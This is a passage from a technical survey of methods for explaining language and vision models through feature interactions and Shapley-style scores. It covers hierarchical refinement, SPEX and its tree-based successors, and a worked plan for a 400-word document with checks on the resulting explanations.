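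MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences, then splits some of them into phrases or words. For summaries, it divides the scores by the largest absolute score and splits up to three sentences whose scaled scores exceed a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. For questions about a short paragraph, it splits only the top sentence. It then computes new scores for the remaining whole sentences and the phrases or words together.

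The framework has two main scoring methods, and both need evaluations in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME masks up to three units at a time and fits a sum of separate effects, using ten evaluations per unit. L-SHAP measures the effect of removing a unit while up to two others within two positions of it are also missing. If the program stores and reuses its results, L-SHAP needs about nine evaluations per unit, or 429 for 50 words.

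For a text of 20 sentences with 12 words each, C-LIME needs 200 evaluations to score the sentences. Splitting two of the sentences into words leaves 18 sentences and 24 words, and scoring these 42 units takes another 420 evaluations. Scoring all 240 words directly would take 2,400.

When the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar each new output is to the original one. This takes one request per mask, while estimating a probability would take many repeated requests. In the experiments, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, gave the rankings closest to those based on the model's own probabilities.

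Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. Higher numbers in the table are better. The last column shows results for the SHAP library's partition explainer, described below, which used at least as many evaluations.

| Task | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Masking one unit at a time | Partition explainer |
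|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries | DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries | Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions | Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME and L-SHAP did best, but their lead was large only for DistilBart. The test may favor these two methods because it removes a small part of the text, as they do when sampling. It does not measure what the refinement contributes, because no column gives results for the same method without refinement. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred the mixed explanations to sentence scores alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

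*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen with L-SHAP to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As in the original experiments, it scores the sentences of a paragraph and then splits the highest-scoring one into words.

### Longer inputs with TextGenSHAP

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to questions about several documents, going from passages to sentences to words. The method adds the passages to an empty prompt in random order and records which additions change the model's answer. A passage's score for an answer is the share of orderings in which adding the passage produced that answer. The method then splits the passages that score above a threshold, 10% or 30% in the experiments. In the next round, it adds their words one by one and every other passage whole.

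Suppose a text has ten passages of 100 words each. With 100 random orderings, scoring every word takes 100,000 runs of the model. Scoring the passages first takes 1,000 runs, and splitting two of them into words and scoring again takes another 20,800. The total of 21,800 is about a fifth of the runs needed to score every word, but it is still more than four times a budget of 5,000, so fewer orderings would be needed.

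On one graphics processor, computing word scores for ten documents took 12 to 20 hours without refinement and about an hour or less with the complete method. Grouping accounts for only part of this gain. TextGenSHAP also checks in one step whether a masked prompt produces a previously generated answer, which is faster than generating the answer word by word. With ten orderings instead of 100, the larger model took about five minutes.

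Enouen and colleagues tested the passage scores by using them to reorder search results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia, a measure of how early the relevant passages appear rose from 84.2 to 87.5 with ten orderings and to 88.5 with 100. On MIRACL, another dataset, it fell from 80.2 to 77.3 under the original relevance labels. They attribute the drop to the small number of labeled passages, and the measure improved when they added model-generated labels. These experiments support the ranking of passages but do not test the word scores.

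Kang and colleagues note that neither MExGen nor TextGenSHAP explicitly computes interactions. One can still use the first stage to choose the players, then fit their individual and pairwise effects. In the 20-sentence text, the 42 mixed units have 903 single and pair coefficients, compared with 28,920 for all 240 words. If the first stage uses 200 of 5,000 evaluations, about five remain for each of the 903 coefficients.

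### Partition trees

The partition explainer in the SHAP library arranges all features in a tree that splits each group into two smaller ones. It computes Owen values for these nested groups, so it measures each group with and without its sibling, and does the same at every level above.

Each split takes two evaluations in each context. Counting a split once for every context, there is one at the top of the tree, four at the next level and 16 at the one after, because the number of groups and the number of contexts both double at each level. A balanced tree with n features therefore takes 2(n² − 1)/3 evaluations, plus two for the empty and intact inputs. The total is 2,732 for 64 features and 10,924 for 128, so a budget of 5,000 is enough for 64 features but not for 128.

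For larger inputs, the program refines only part of the tree. According to SHAP's source code, it always splits the group with the largest weighted effect, which is the change in output from the group's presence in a given context multiplied by the weight of that context. It stops after 500 evaluations by default. If it split the tree evenly, 500 evaluations would resolve the first four levels, or 16 groups, and about two thirds of the fifth. Features in a group that hasn't been split share its score equally.

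Sharing a group's credit equally makes sense for neighboring words or pixels but can be misleading for columns. SHAP's *Partition explainer* says the library therefore uses other methods for tables by default. Those methods can follow the same tree without leaving any credit on groups, and all of them agree if the budget is unlimited. Users can also define their own column hierarchy with more than two branches. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains that a group with K branches then takes on the order of 2^K evaluations.

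For images, the library's tree cuts rectangles in half along their longer side. Reaching an object that lies across several cuts takes many splits. ShapBPT replaces these rectangles with a binary partition tree, which follows the colors and shapes in the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

(squared color range) · (area) · √(perimeter)

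where all three refer to the merged region. Similar colors and compact shapes therefore merge first, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. Building the tree takes no model runs. The method then splits regions from the top down, starting with those that have the highest scores.

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT in seven experiments on image classification, object detection, facial attributes and manufacturing defects. They scored how quickly the output changed as the program added or removed important pixels, and how well those pixels matched a human outline of the object. ShapBPT consistently outperformed the rectangular tree with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, and it beat most of the competing methods even with 100.

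Matching an outline is weak evidence of faithfulness on its own, because regions that follow color boundaries tend to match outlines whatever the model does. One of the experiments avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose output was the visible share of the object's pixels, so the outline was the correct answer.

### Important interactions that refinement misses

Refinement assumes that a unit with a low score contains nothing of interest. A review might have three sentences, A, B and C, where C always adds 1 to the score. In the first case, A is "Critics called it a failure" and B is "They were wrong". Each sounds negative alone, but B reverses A. In the second case, A and B are equally strong praise, and either one raises the score as much as both together.

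| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Shapley value of A and of B | Drop from masking A or B alone | Drop from masking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, A and B have an interaction of 4, the largest effect in the review, but both have a Shapley value of 0. A method that expands the sentence with the highest Shapley value will expand C and never A or B. Masking one sentence at a time would find A and B, but it misses the repetition in the second case.

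Each refinement method therefore has its own blind spots:

- **L-SHAP** gives two repeated sentences scores of zero if they are three or more positions apart, because it never compares removing one with the other already missing.
- **C-LIME** rarely masks both. In a text of 20 sentences, only one in 190 of the masks that remove two sentences removes a particular pair.
- **TextGenSHAP** divides the credit among repeated passages. If any one of four passages is enough to produce the answer, each scores 25%, and a threshold of 30% opens none of them.
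- **The partition explainer** finds the reversal if A and B are in different branches, because it looks at the size of the effect in each context before averaging. If they share a branch, the branch as a whole changes nothing, and it stays closed until all branches with an effect are finished.

The published tests hardly address this problem, since they mostly check whether the highest-scoring parts matter. A safer procedure is to fit pairs of coarse units before expanding any of them, then expand both members of every strong pair. For 25 sentences, this requires 325 coefficients, which a budget of 5,000 evaluations easily covers. The procedure finds both cases in the table as long as A and B are separate units.

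If they are in the same unit, one has to look inside it. Masking each member of a closed group alone, as described in the last section, would reveal the reversal but not the repetition. With repetition, though, the group as a whole would have a clear effect and would probably be opened anyway. When there are too many groups to check, opening a few low-scoring ones at random gives a rough idea of how much the refinement has missed.

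### How much the segmentation changes the result

Few experiments change only the segmentation and measure how much the scores or rankings change. The comparison between ShapBPT and the rectangular tree comes closest, because both use the same kind of score and the same budgets. In a survey, 20 people each ranked four kinds of explanation for four images. They ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and the rectangular tree first in 6%, with average ranks of 1.79 and 3.24. The segmentation affects how useful an explanation looks, but the survey did not measure how often the most important region changed.

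Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how rankings change with the value function, but not with the segmentation. When they compared generated texts in two ways, the rank correlation between the resulting scores was 0.75 on one task and 0.83 on another, where 1 means identical rankings.

The same measurement works for segmentations. One computes scores with two different groupings, sums each set within regions whose boundaries no group crosses, such as whole paragraphs, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of totals. Rerunning one grouping with new random masks shows how much of the difference in rankings is sampling noise.

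With exact Shapley values, the totals can differ only if the value function has interactions among three or more features, as the last section explained. A difference well beyond the noise therefore suggests such interactions or, if the method refines in stages, groups that it should have split. For images, the borders of two segmentations rarely coincide, so one must first spread each segment's score over its pixels, which also adds some difference.

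## Keeping a few selected interactions

Limiting the order and grouping features both discard interactions by a rule chosen in advance. Another approach is to assume that only a few coefficients matter, whatever their order, and to search for them. In the three-word example, the Fourier coefficients of "never fails" (1.75) and of the whole phrase (−0.75) together account for 85% of the variance. The best fit with all single words and pairs reaches 87% but uses seven coefficients.

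Keeping only selected interactions eliminates more coefficients as the text gets longer. A 500-word review has more than 20 million coefficients up to order 3, but Kang and colleagues report that SPEX kept only about 100 for reviews of 256 to 511 words. The hard part is finding those 100 without testing every set of words.

### How SPEX locates large coefficients

SPEX runs the model on masks that make the Fourier coefficients add up in known groups. It starts with b random sets of players, each containing about half of them. For each of the 2^b combinations of these sets, it builds a mask that keeps the players belonging to an odd number of the sets in that combination. A fast Fourier transform of the resulting 2^b values gives 2^b sums, called bins. Each Fourier coefficient of the full value function goes into exactly one bin.

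Suppose b = 2 and the two sets are {never} and {fails, impress}. The four masks keep nothing, "never", "fails impress" and all three words, with values of 0, −1, −2 and 4. The transform gives four bins with two coefficients each:

| Sets in the bin | Sum | Sum after flipping "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| none; fails, impress | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | −0.25 |
| never; never, fails, impress | −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25 | 0.25 |
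| fails; impress | −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75 | −0.25 |
| never, fails; never, impress | 1.75 + 0 = 1.75 | −1.75 |

Flipping "fails" means removing it from the masks that keep it and adding it to the others. This takes four new evaluations and reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains "fails". The last bin goes from 1.75 to −1.75, so it has one large coefficient, whose set contains "fails". "Never fails" is the only set in that bin that fits. The second bin shrinks in magnitude, from −1.25 to 0.25, which can happen only if it has at least two nonzero coefficients.

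SPEX flips several words at once, because flipping them one at a time would take as many flips as there are words. The sign changes if the unknown set contains an odd number of the flipped players, so each flip shows whether that number is odd or even. For inputs of 216 to 466 players, 45 flips are enough to identify any set of up to five players, although there can be about 180 billion such sets.

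The flips come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code for messages sent over a noisy channel. Here the noise comes from the smaller coefficients in the same bin, which can produce wrong answers. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the size of the set plus the number of wrong answers is at most five. This guarantee covers a pair with up to three wrong answers out of 45, but it covers a set of five players only if all 45 answers are correct. To recover some of the sets that fail this condition, SPEX also tries reversing the least certain answers. At this setting, it can't recover sets of more than five players.

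SPEX accepts a decoded set only if the set belongs in the bin it was decoded from and closely predicts the bin's signs. It then estimates the set's coefficient by averaging the bin's values after correcting their signs.

To separate coefficients that share a bin, SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent choices of random sets. In the example, a second choice of {fails} and {impress} puts "fails" and "never fails" in one bin, with a sum of 1.5. Subtracting the known coefficient of "never fails", 1.75, leaves −0.25 for "fails". Subtracting that from the third bin in the table leaves −0.5 for "impress". SPEX keeps decoding and subtracting until it finds no new coefficients.

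### Evaluations and accuracy of SPEX

With p flips, SPEX needs 3·2^b·(p + 1) evaluations. The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so the choice of b affects the number of evaluations much more.

| Players | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

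Only b = 4 fits a budget of 5,000 at these lengths. It gives just 16 bins per choice of random sets, so with 100 important coefficients, the average bin would hold about six. The method will probably find only the coefficients that are much larger than the others in their bins.

Kang and colleagues used b = 8 for their main results. The table compares the R² of SPEX on random test masks with the best linear scores, which have no interactions, and with the best fit of all interactions up to a feasible order.

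| Inputs | SPEX | Linear scores | All low-order interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
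| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | |

SPEX's main benefit is that it still works on long inputs. Where a full low-order fit is feasible, that fit does about as well as SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest that for inputs of moderate length, one could list all low-order Fourier terms and fit them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

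SPEX kept about 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, each for a set of at most five words. These coefficients cover at most 410 words, so over half of the words in a typical review of this length have no coefficient. SPEX found no large effect for those words, but they may still have some influence.

Some of the selected interactions are informative. Human annotators marked which sentences answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did at every budget tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

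In the altered trolley problem described earlier, SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction pushed GPT-4o mini towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible but based on one prompt.

### ProxySPEX: using smaller effects to find larger ones

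Butler and colleagues use fewer evaluations by relying on a second regularity, which they call hierarchy. If a set of players has a large Fourier coefficient, some of its subsets usually do too.

To test this, they took 20 samples from film-review classification and image captioning and ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. They then listed the largest coefficients and checked, for each set, what share of its subsets with one fewer player were also on the list. The average share was consistently above 80% for both tasks.

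This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because single players score 100% almost automatically. A single player's only smaller subset is the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and will usually be on the list. A list with the constant, 79 single players and 20 pairs would reach 80% even if none of the pairs' members appeared on it.

A second measure is more convincing. Nearly all listed sets could be built from a single player by adding the others one at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. A smaller share of sets had all their subsets on the list, and that share fell as the list grew.

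Decision trees are well suited to this structure because they split on one player at a time. If splitting on "fails" already improves the predictions, a second split on "never" can capture their interaction. ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones:

1. Run the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs and choose their settings by cross-validation.
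3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Refit these coefficients by regression if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step works upwards from the leaves. Consider a tree that splits on "fails" and then on "never", and predicts the average of the values with and without "impress":

| | "never" absent | "never" present |
|---|---|---|
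| "fails" absent | 1 | −1.5 |
| "fails" present | −2 | 2.5 |

At each split, the program takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches, subtracting the "present" branch from the "absent" one. The first row gives −0.25 and 1.25, and the second gives 0.25 and −2.25. Combining the rows in the same way gives the Fourier coefficients found earlier: 0 for the constant, −0.5 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for the pair.

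Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 players. For n players, they used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n masks, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word text. ProxySPEX predicted held-out outputs better than a lasso without interactions, and the difference grew as they used more masks.

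On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX to reach the same R². Fitting the trees also takes time, so ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast overall for the small sentiment model and five times as fast for CLIP.

The two papers disagree somewhat about SPEX at small budgets. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX often beat linear scores even at b = 4, but Butler and colleagues found it competitive with the lasso only at their largest budgets. Butler and colleagues used only long inputs, which may explain the difference. For a long text and a budget of 5,000, ProxySPEX is the safer choice.

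Boosted trees can fail when large interactions have no smaller effects to reveal them. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five players, with no coefficients for any of their subsets. Boosted trees fitted it poorly, although they had clearly outperformed the lasso, random forests and neural networks on a function that included all the subsets. With a pure five-way parity, no single split improves the predictions, so nothing guides the tree's first four splits. SPEX doesn't rely on smaller effects, so such functions are the best reason to use it despite the larger samples it needs.

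The same method works when the players are parts of the model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as players and measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads. They used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to remove. On the remaining questions, the resulting models were more accurate than those pruned with a lasso or with the best of 5,000 random subsets.

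### ProxySHAP: exact scores from the trees

In ProxySPEX, the number of Fourier coefficients can grow exponentially with tree depth, and any errors the trees make carry over into the explanation. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, addresses both problems.

It calculates interaction scores directly from the leaves. Suppose a leaf predicts c when r particular players are present and ℓ others are absent. Let S be a set of s players that all appear among the leaf's conditions, and let u be the number of them that must be absent. The leaf then adds the following amount to the score of S:

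c · Σ_{i=0}^{ℓ−u} (−1)^{i+u} · C(ℓ−u, i) · q(i+u+r)

Here q(t) is the weight of a Möbius coefficient of order t in the earlier conversion formula for the chosen index. For Shapley interactions, for example, q(t) = 1/(t − s + 1).

The earlier leaf predicts −2 when "fails" is present and "never" is absent. It adds −2 × (1 − 1/2) = −1 to the Shapley value of "fails", −2 × (−1/2) = 1 to that of "never", and 2 to their interaction.

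The formula depends only on the numbers of players, not their identities, so the sum has at most ℓ + 1 terms. Expanding the leaf into all its Möbius coefficients would take 2^ℓ terms. For one interaction, the total work is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees.

Two players that never appear on the same path from root to leaf have an interaction of exactly zero. A set of 100 trees with six levels has at most 6,400 leaves, and the path to each leaf contains at most 15 pairs. So at most 96,000 of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand players can have a nonzero interaction.

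The optional residual correction described earlier makes the result exact once the sample includes all coalitions, but with a realistic budget its variance can outweigh the benefit.

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, usually with 30 inputs per dataset. Where they knew the true interactions, they measured squared error relative to the squared size of those interactions. ProxySHAP had the lowest error at both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. Previously, ProxySPEX was best at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones.

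The benchmark somewhat favors tree surrogates, because many of the explained models are boosted trees. This matters most beyond 1,000 columns, where all the explained models are tree models. ProxySHAP was faster and more accurate than ProxySPEX there, but those results show how well trees imitate other trees. ProxySHAP also kept its lead on neural networks for tables, text, images and graphs, which is better evidence that the method works generally. A linear surrogate with interaction terms sometimes did even better, but it has too many terms for large inputs.

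The CLIP experiment is the largest test on a neural network without a tree-like structure. It used 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 players each, two versions of CLIP, and budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. Because the true interactions are unknown at this size, Thies and colleagues added and removed players in order of importance and measured how quickly CLIP's similarity score rose and fell. ProxySHAP without the correction gave a better combination of accuracy and running time than both ProxySPEX and the linear regression previously used for this task. A comparison by R² gave a similar result.

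### Selecting candidates for a regression

One can also use the trees only to choose which interactions to include, and then estimate the coefficients by regression. OddSHAP, a Shapley value estimator from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), works this way.

Even-order Fourier coefficients do not affect Shapley values, so OddSHAP removes them. It samples each coalition with its complement and takes half the difference of their values. In the three-word example, "never fails" scores 1 and its complement "impress" scores 2, so half the difference is −0.5. The eight values reduce to four half-differences, just enough to determine the coefficients of the three single words and the triple.

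The same argument proves the conjecture from *PolySHAP* about odd and even orders, because going from an odd order to the next even one adds terms that affect only the even part.

OddSHAP fits boosted trees to the samples, selects the largest odd-order interactions, and runs a regression on these and all single players. By default it allows one coefficient for every ten evaluations. If the budget is fewer than ten evaluations per player, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

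At 10,000 evaluations, the regression has about 1,000 terms. Including interactions reduced the squared error of the Shapley values by a factor of at least six on every dataset, and by a factor of 62 on a breast-cancer table with 30 columns. Adding too many interactions made the estimates worse again. Pairing the samples leaves 5,000 differences to fit, so a regression with 5,000 coefficients would have only one equation per unknown.

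With a budget of about 100 evaluations per player, OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 methods on eight datasets. But on the two neural networks, it was slightly behind RegressionMSR, which corrects a tree surrogate in the same way as ProxySHAP.

A method that treats all interactions of order 5 and above as zero had about 35 times the error of OddSHAP on DistilBERT and 41 times on a vision transformer. But on the breast-cancer dataset, where the model was a tree ensemble, its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. A separate estimate of variance by order also showed that orders 5 and above matter in the neural networks but hardly at all in the tree models. These results are a good argument for selecting interactions of any order when explaining neural networks.

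Fumagalli and colleagues use a simpler selection rule in *PolySHAP*. They include all interactions up to a given order, then some of the next order. Besides the version mentioned earlier, which includes half of the triples, they tried one that adds d·log C(d, 3) triples for d players. With 101 players and a natural logarithm, this is about 1,200 of the 166,650 possible triples. They leave detecting important interactions to future work.

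On large inputs, OddSHAP achieved larger gains than PolySHAP, whose gains were modest. For a health table with 79 columns, OddSHAP's error was about a tenth that of the regression without interactions. The choice of feature triples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

### Screening pairs by feature attribution

For models that combine text and images, scoring single features first and then testing only pairs of important ones saves computation. Kim, Babiker and colleagues applied this to classifiers of film genres, app screens and hateful tweets in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026). They scored each word piece and image patch using the model's gradients and attention weights, kept the top 10% to 30% of each input type, and paired the remaining word pieces with the remaining image patches.

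They estimated the Shapley interaction of each pair from only four random contexts. Each context takes four evaluations, one for every combination of keeping and masking the two features. With 196 image patches and 100 word pieces, testing all 19,600 pairs of a patch and a word piece would take 313,600 evaluations. Keeping only the top 10% of patches and the top 10% of word pieces leaves about 200 pairs, which take about 3,200 evaluations.

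The screening also changes what the scores measure. Because the contexts contain only shortlisted features and all other features stay masked, the scores describe how two features interact in a heavily masked input. The two features may interact differently in the intact input.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of features from the top 10% had stronger interactions than pairs from the next two tenths, on all three datasets. This supports the screening, but they averaged only the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of pairs in each group. Estimates from four contexts are noisy, and features with larger effects probably have noisier interaction scores, which would raise the top group's average even if the true interactions were equal.

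They also masked 5% of the pairs formed from the top features and compared the highest-scoring pairs with randomly chosen ones:

| Dataset and measure | Nothing masked | Random pairs | Highest Shapley interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (F1 score) | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| App screens (accuracy) | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.480 |
| Hateful tweets (accuracy) | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The advantage over random pairs is small for film genres and absent for the tweets, although Kim and colleagues describe it as consistent across all three datasets. Most of the drop comes from masking features that are important on their own, whether or not they interact strongly, so the experiment is better evidence for the attribution scores than for the pair scores.

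Attribution screening has the same weakness as ProxySPEX. Two features with small individual scores never become a candidate pair, however strongly they interact. To check for missed interactions, one can add some random pairs of low-scoring features to the candidate list.

### When sparsity fails

Kang and colleagues note that SPEX can fail if the value function isn't sparse. The ten-word effect described earlier is one such case, because it spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients.

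The effects can also be simple but numerous. Suppose a score adds up equal contributions from 1,000 words. Each word accounts for 0.1% of the variance, so keeping only the 200 largest coefficients gives an R² of 0.20, while an ordinary linear fit would be exact. OddSHAP avoids this problem by always including a term for each individual player and selecting only among the interactions. The same precaution makes sense for any sparse fit whose budget allows it.

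On DROP paragraphs of 64 to 127 words, SPEX left about half of the variance unexplained even at its largest setting. The unexplained half could come from many small coefficients or from a few large ones that the search missed, and R² alone isn't enough to tell which.

The evidence for sparsity in language models comes mostly from small models. Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and single examples on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model and GPT-4o mini. For the question-answering tests of ProxySPEX, the main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but the appendix lists the 3-billion one. The value function in these tests was the probability of a short answer. It is an open question whether a few hundred coefficients would also describe a much larger model writing a long answer.

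## Choosing a reduction and checking the result

The following calculation uses an invented document of 400 words, in 20 sentences of 20 words each. The budget is the usual 5,000 evaluations for fitting, plus the 1,000 held back for checks. The goal is to find which parts of the text interact and, where possible, which words are responsible.

### A 400-word document with 5,000 evaluations

With words as players, there are 400 single effects and 79,800 pairwise effects, for a total of 80,200 unknowns. That is 16 unknowns per evaluation, so a full pairwise fit is impossible.

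A tree-based sparse search such as ProxySPEX does not need an equation for every pair. But the smallest budget in Butler and colleagues' accuracy tests was 2·n·log₂ n, which is about 6,900 evaluations for 400 words. One could still run the search with 5,000, but those tests don't show how well it would work.

Sentences are a better starting point. Twenty of them have 210 coefficients up to order 2 and 1,350 up to order 3.

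| Players | Number | Single and pair coefficients | Evaluations | Evaluations per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 400 | 80,200 | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| All sentences | 20 | 210 | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| 40 words and 18 sentences | 58 | 1,711 | 3,000 | 1.75 |

The first 2,000 evaluations go to the sentences. In HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, pairs left 34% of the variance unexplained and triples left 28%. If this document behaves similarly, the earlier approximation for held-out error predicts an R² of about 0.62 for pairs and 0.14 for triples, so limiting the order to pairs is the better choice.

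Suppose the strongest interaction is between sentences 4 and 11. Splitting both into words gives 40 words and 18 whole sentences, or 58 players. The remaining 3,000 evaluations are barely enough for a pairwise fit. By the same approximation, its held-out error would be about 2.3 times that of the best possible pairwise fit.

Boosted trees are probably safer here. For 58 players, a budget of 3,000 evaluations is almost 9·n·log₂ n, slightly more than the largest budget in Butler and colleagues' tests. Both fits can use the same masks, so one can try both and keep whichever predicts new masks better. Thies and colleagues recommend the residual correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, so it is best left out.

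The second fit can also reuse the 2,000 sentence masks, but they add at most 211 independent equations to the pairwise fit, because every mask keeps or removes each of sentences 4 and 11 in full.

### What this plan misses

The second stage gives separate scores to 780 of the 79,800 word pairs, just under 1%. If a sentence was not split into words, its single score does not show a double negative inside it separately. If a word in sentence 4 interacts with a word in sentence 7, the explanation shows only an interaction between the first word and the whole of sentence 7. If the first stage picked the wrong sentences, most of the 3,000 later evaluations describe words that hardly matter.

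A narrower question can lead to a very different plan. Suppose we want to know which pairs of words within a sentence interact in the text as written. We can evaluate the intact text, the text without each single word, and the text without each pair of words from the same sentence. For 20 sentences of 20 words each, this takes 1 + 400 + 20 × 190 = 4,201 evaluations and gives the exact interaction in the intact text for all 3,800 pairs, without any fitting. It does not cover pairs that span two sentences or show how a pair behaves when other words are missing.

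If the question is which passage matters, even a sentence may be too small a unit. Testing every coalition of ten two-sentence passages takes 1,024 evaluations, which leaves almost 4,000 for examining the important passages in more detail.

To learn about single sentences instead, we could spend all 5,000 evaluations on the 20 sentences. Pairs would still give a slightly higher R² than triples, about 0.65 compared with 0.62, but triples would do better from about 6,700 evaluations.

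### The checks and their signs of failure

The evaluation counts in this table are for the 400-word document. The first five checks use 896 of the 1,000 evaluations held back, leaving 104 for testing pairs directly.

| Check | Evaluations | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. R² on fresh random masks | 300 per stage | R² is near or below zero, or no higher than for single scores |
| 2. R² on masks near the full input | 100 | R² is much lower than in the first check |
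| 3. Deletion and insertion | up to 116 | Inputs with high predicted values score no higher than inputs with low ones |
| 4. Splitting a group and re-scoring | 61 | The parts have large effects that cancel in the group's score |
| 5. Shifting group boundaries | 19 | A shifted group matters far more than the sentences it overlaps, or the ranking of regions changes |
| 6. Repeating with new samples | none, if one splits the existing sample | Scores change by as much as the differences one wants to report |
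| 7. Testing a reported pair directly | 4 per context | The interaction is near zero or has the wrong sign in most contexts |

### Fresh random masks

With 300 test masks, an R² of 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is small enough to detect a useless explanation but too large to distinguish between two good ones.

Some widely used explanations fail this check badly. For film reviews of 256 to 511 words, Kang and colleagues measured an average R² of −6.77 for Shapley values, while single-word scores fitted to random masks reached 0.62. The third-order Shapley-Taylor scores mentioned earlier averaged an R² of −710.85 for reviews of 16 to 31 words. Shapley values that fail this check can still be used to divide up the output, but not to predict it.

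### Why group masks cannot test the inside of a group

The masks must split the text as finely as the explanation does. A text with 400 words and 20 sentences has 2^400 possible word masks, but only 2^20 of them keep or remove every sentence as a whole. A sentence-level fit and its R² on sentence masks depend only on the model's outputs for those masks, so neither would change if the model responded differently to masks that remove only part of a sentence.

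In the three-word example, the coefficients found earlier for the groups "never fails" and "impress" (1 and 2, with an interaction of 1) have an R² of 1 on group masks, whatever the value of "never impress".

If a reader divides the group's scores equally between its two words, "never" gets 0.5 on its own and 0.5 for its interaction with "impress". The prediction for "never impress" is then 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3, but the true value is −2. R² on group masks was perfect despite this error.

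### Masks near the full input

For the second check, one can keep each player with probability 0.9. With 20 sentences, this removes two on average, but about 12% of the masks remove none, and one should redraw those.

In the three-word example, the best fit using only separate word effects has an R² of 0.13 over uniform masks. When each word is kept with probability 0.9, the same effects have an R² of −0.24, which means they predict worse than a constant. The best fit over uniform masks that also includes pairwise effects passes both checks, with an R² of 0.87 in the first and 0.90 in the second.

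If a fit is inaccurate only near the full input, one can refit it to masks that keep most of the input. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP and similar models in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They fitted single and pair scores to masks that kept each word piece or image patch with probability p, and compared p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In deletion tests, the fit with p = 0.7 did better until half of the input was missing, after which the fit with p = 0.3 did better.

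The choice of p can reverse the sign of a score. The average interaction of "never" and "impress" is −3 + 6p, so a pairwise fit gives −1.2 at p = 0.3 and 1.2 at p = 0.7. Each fit is correct for its own masks, so an explanation should include a description of the masks used.

### Deletion and insertion

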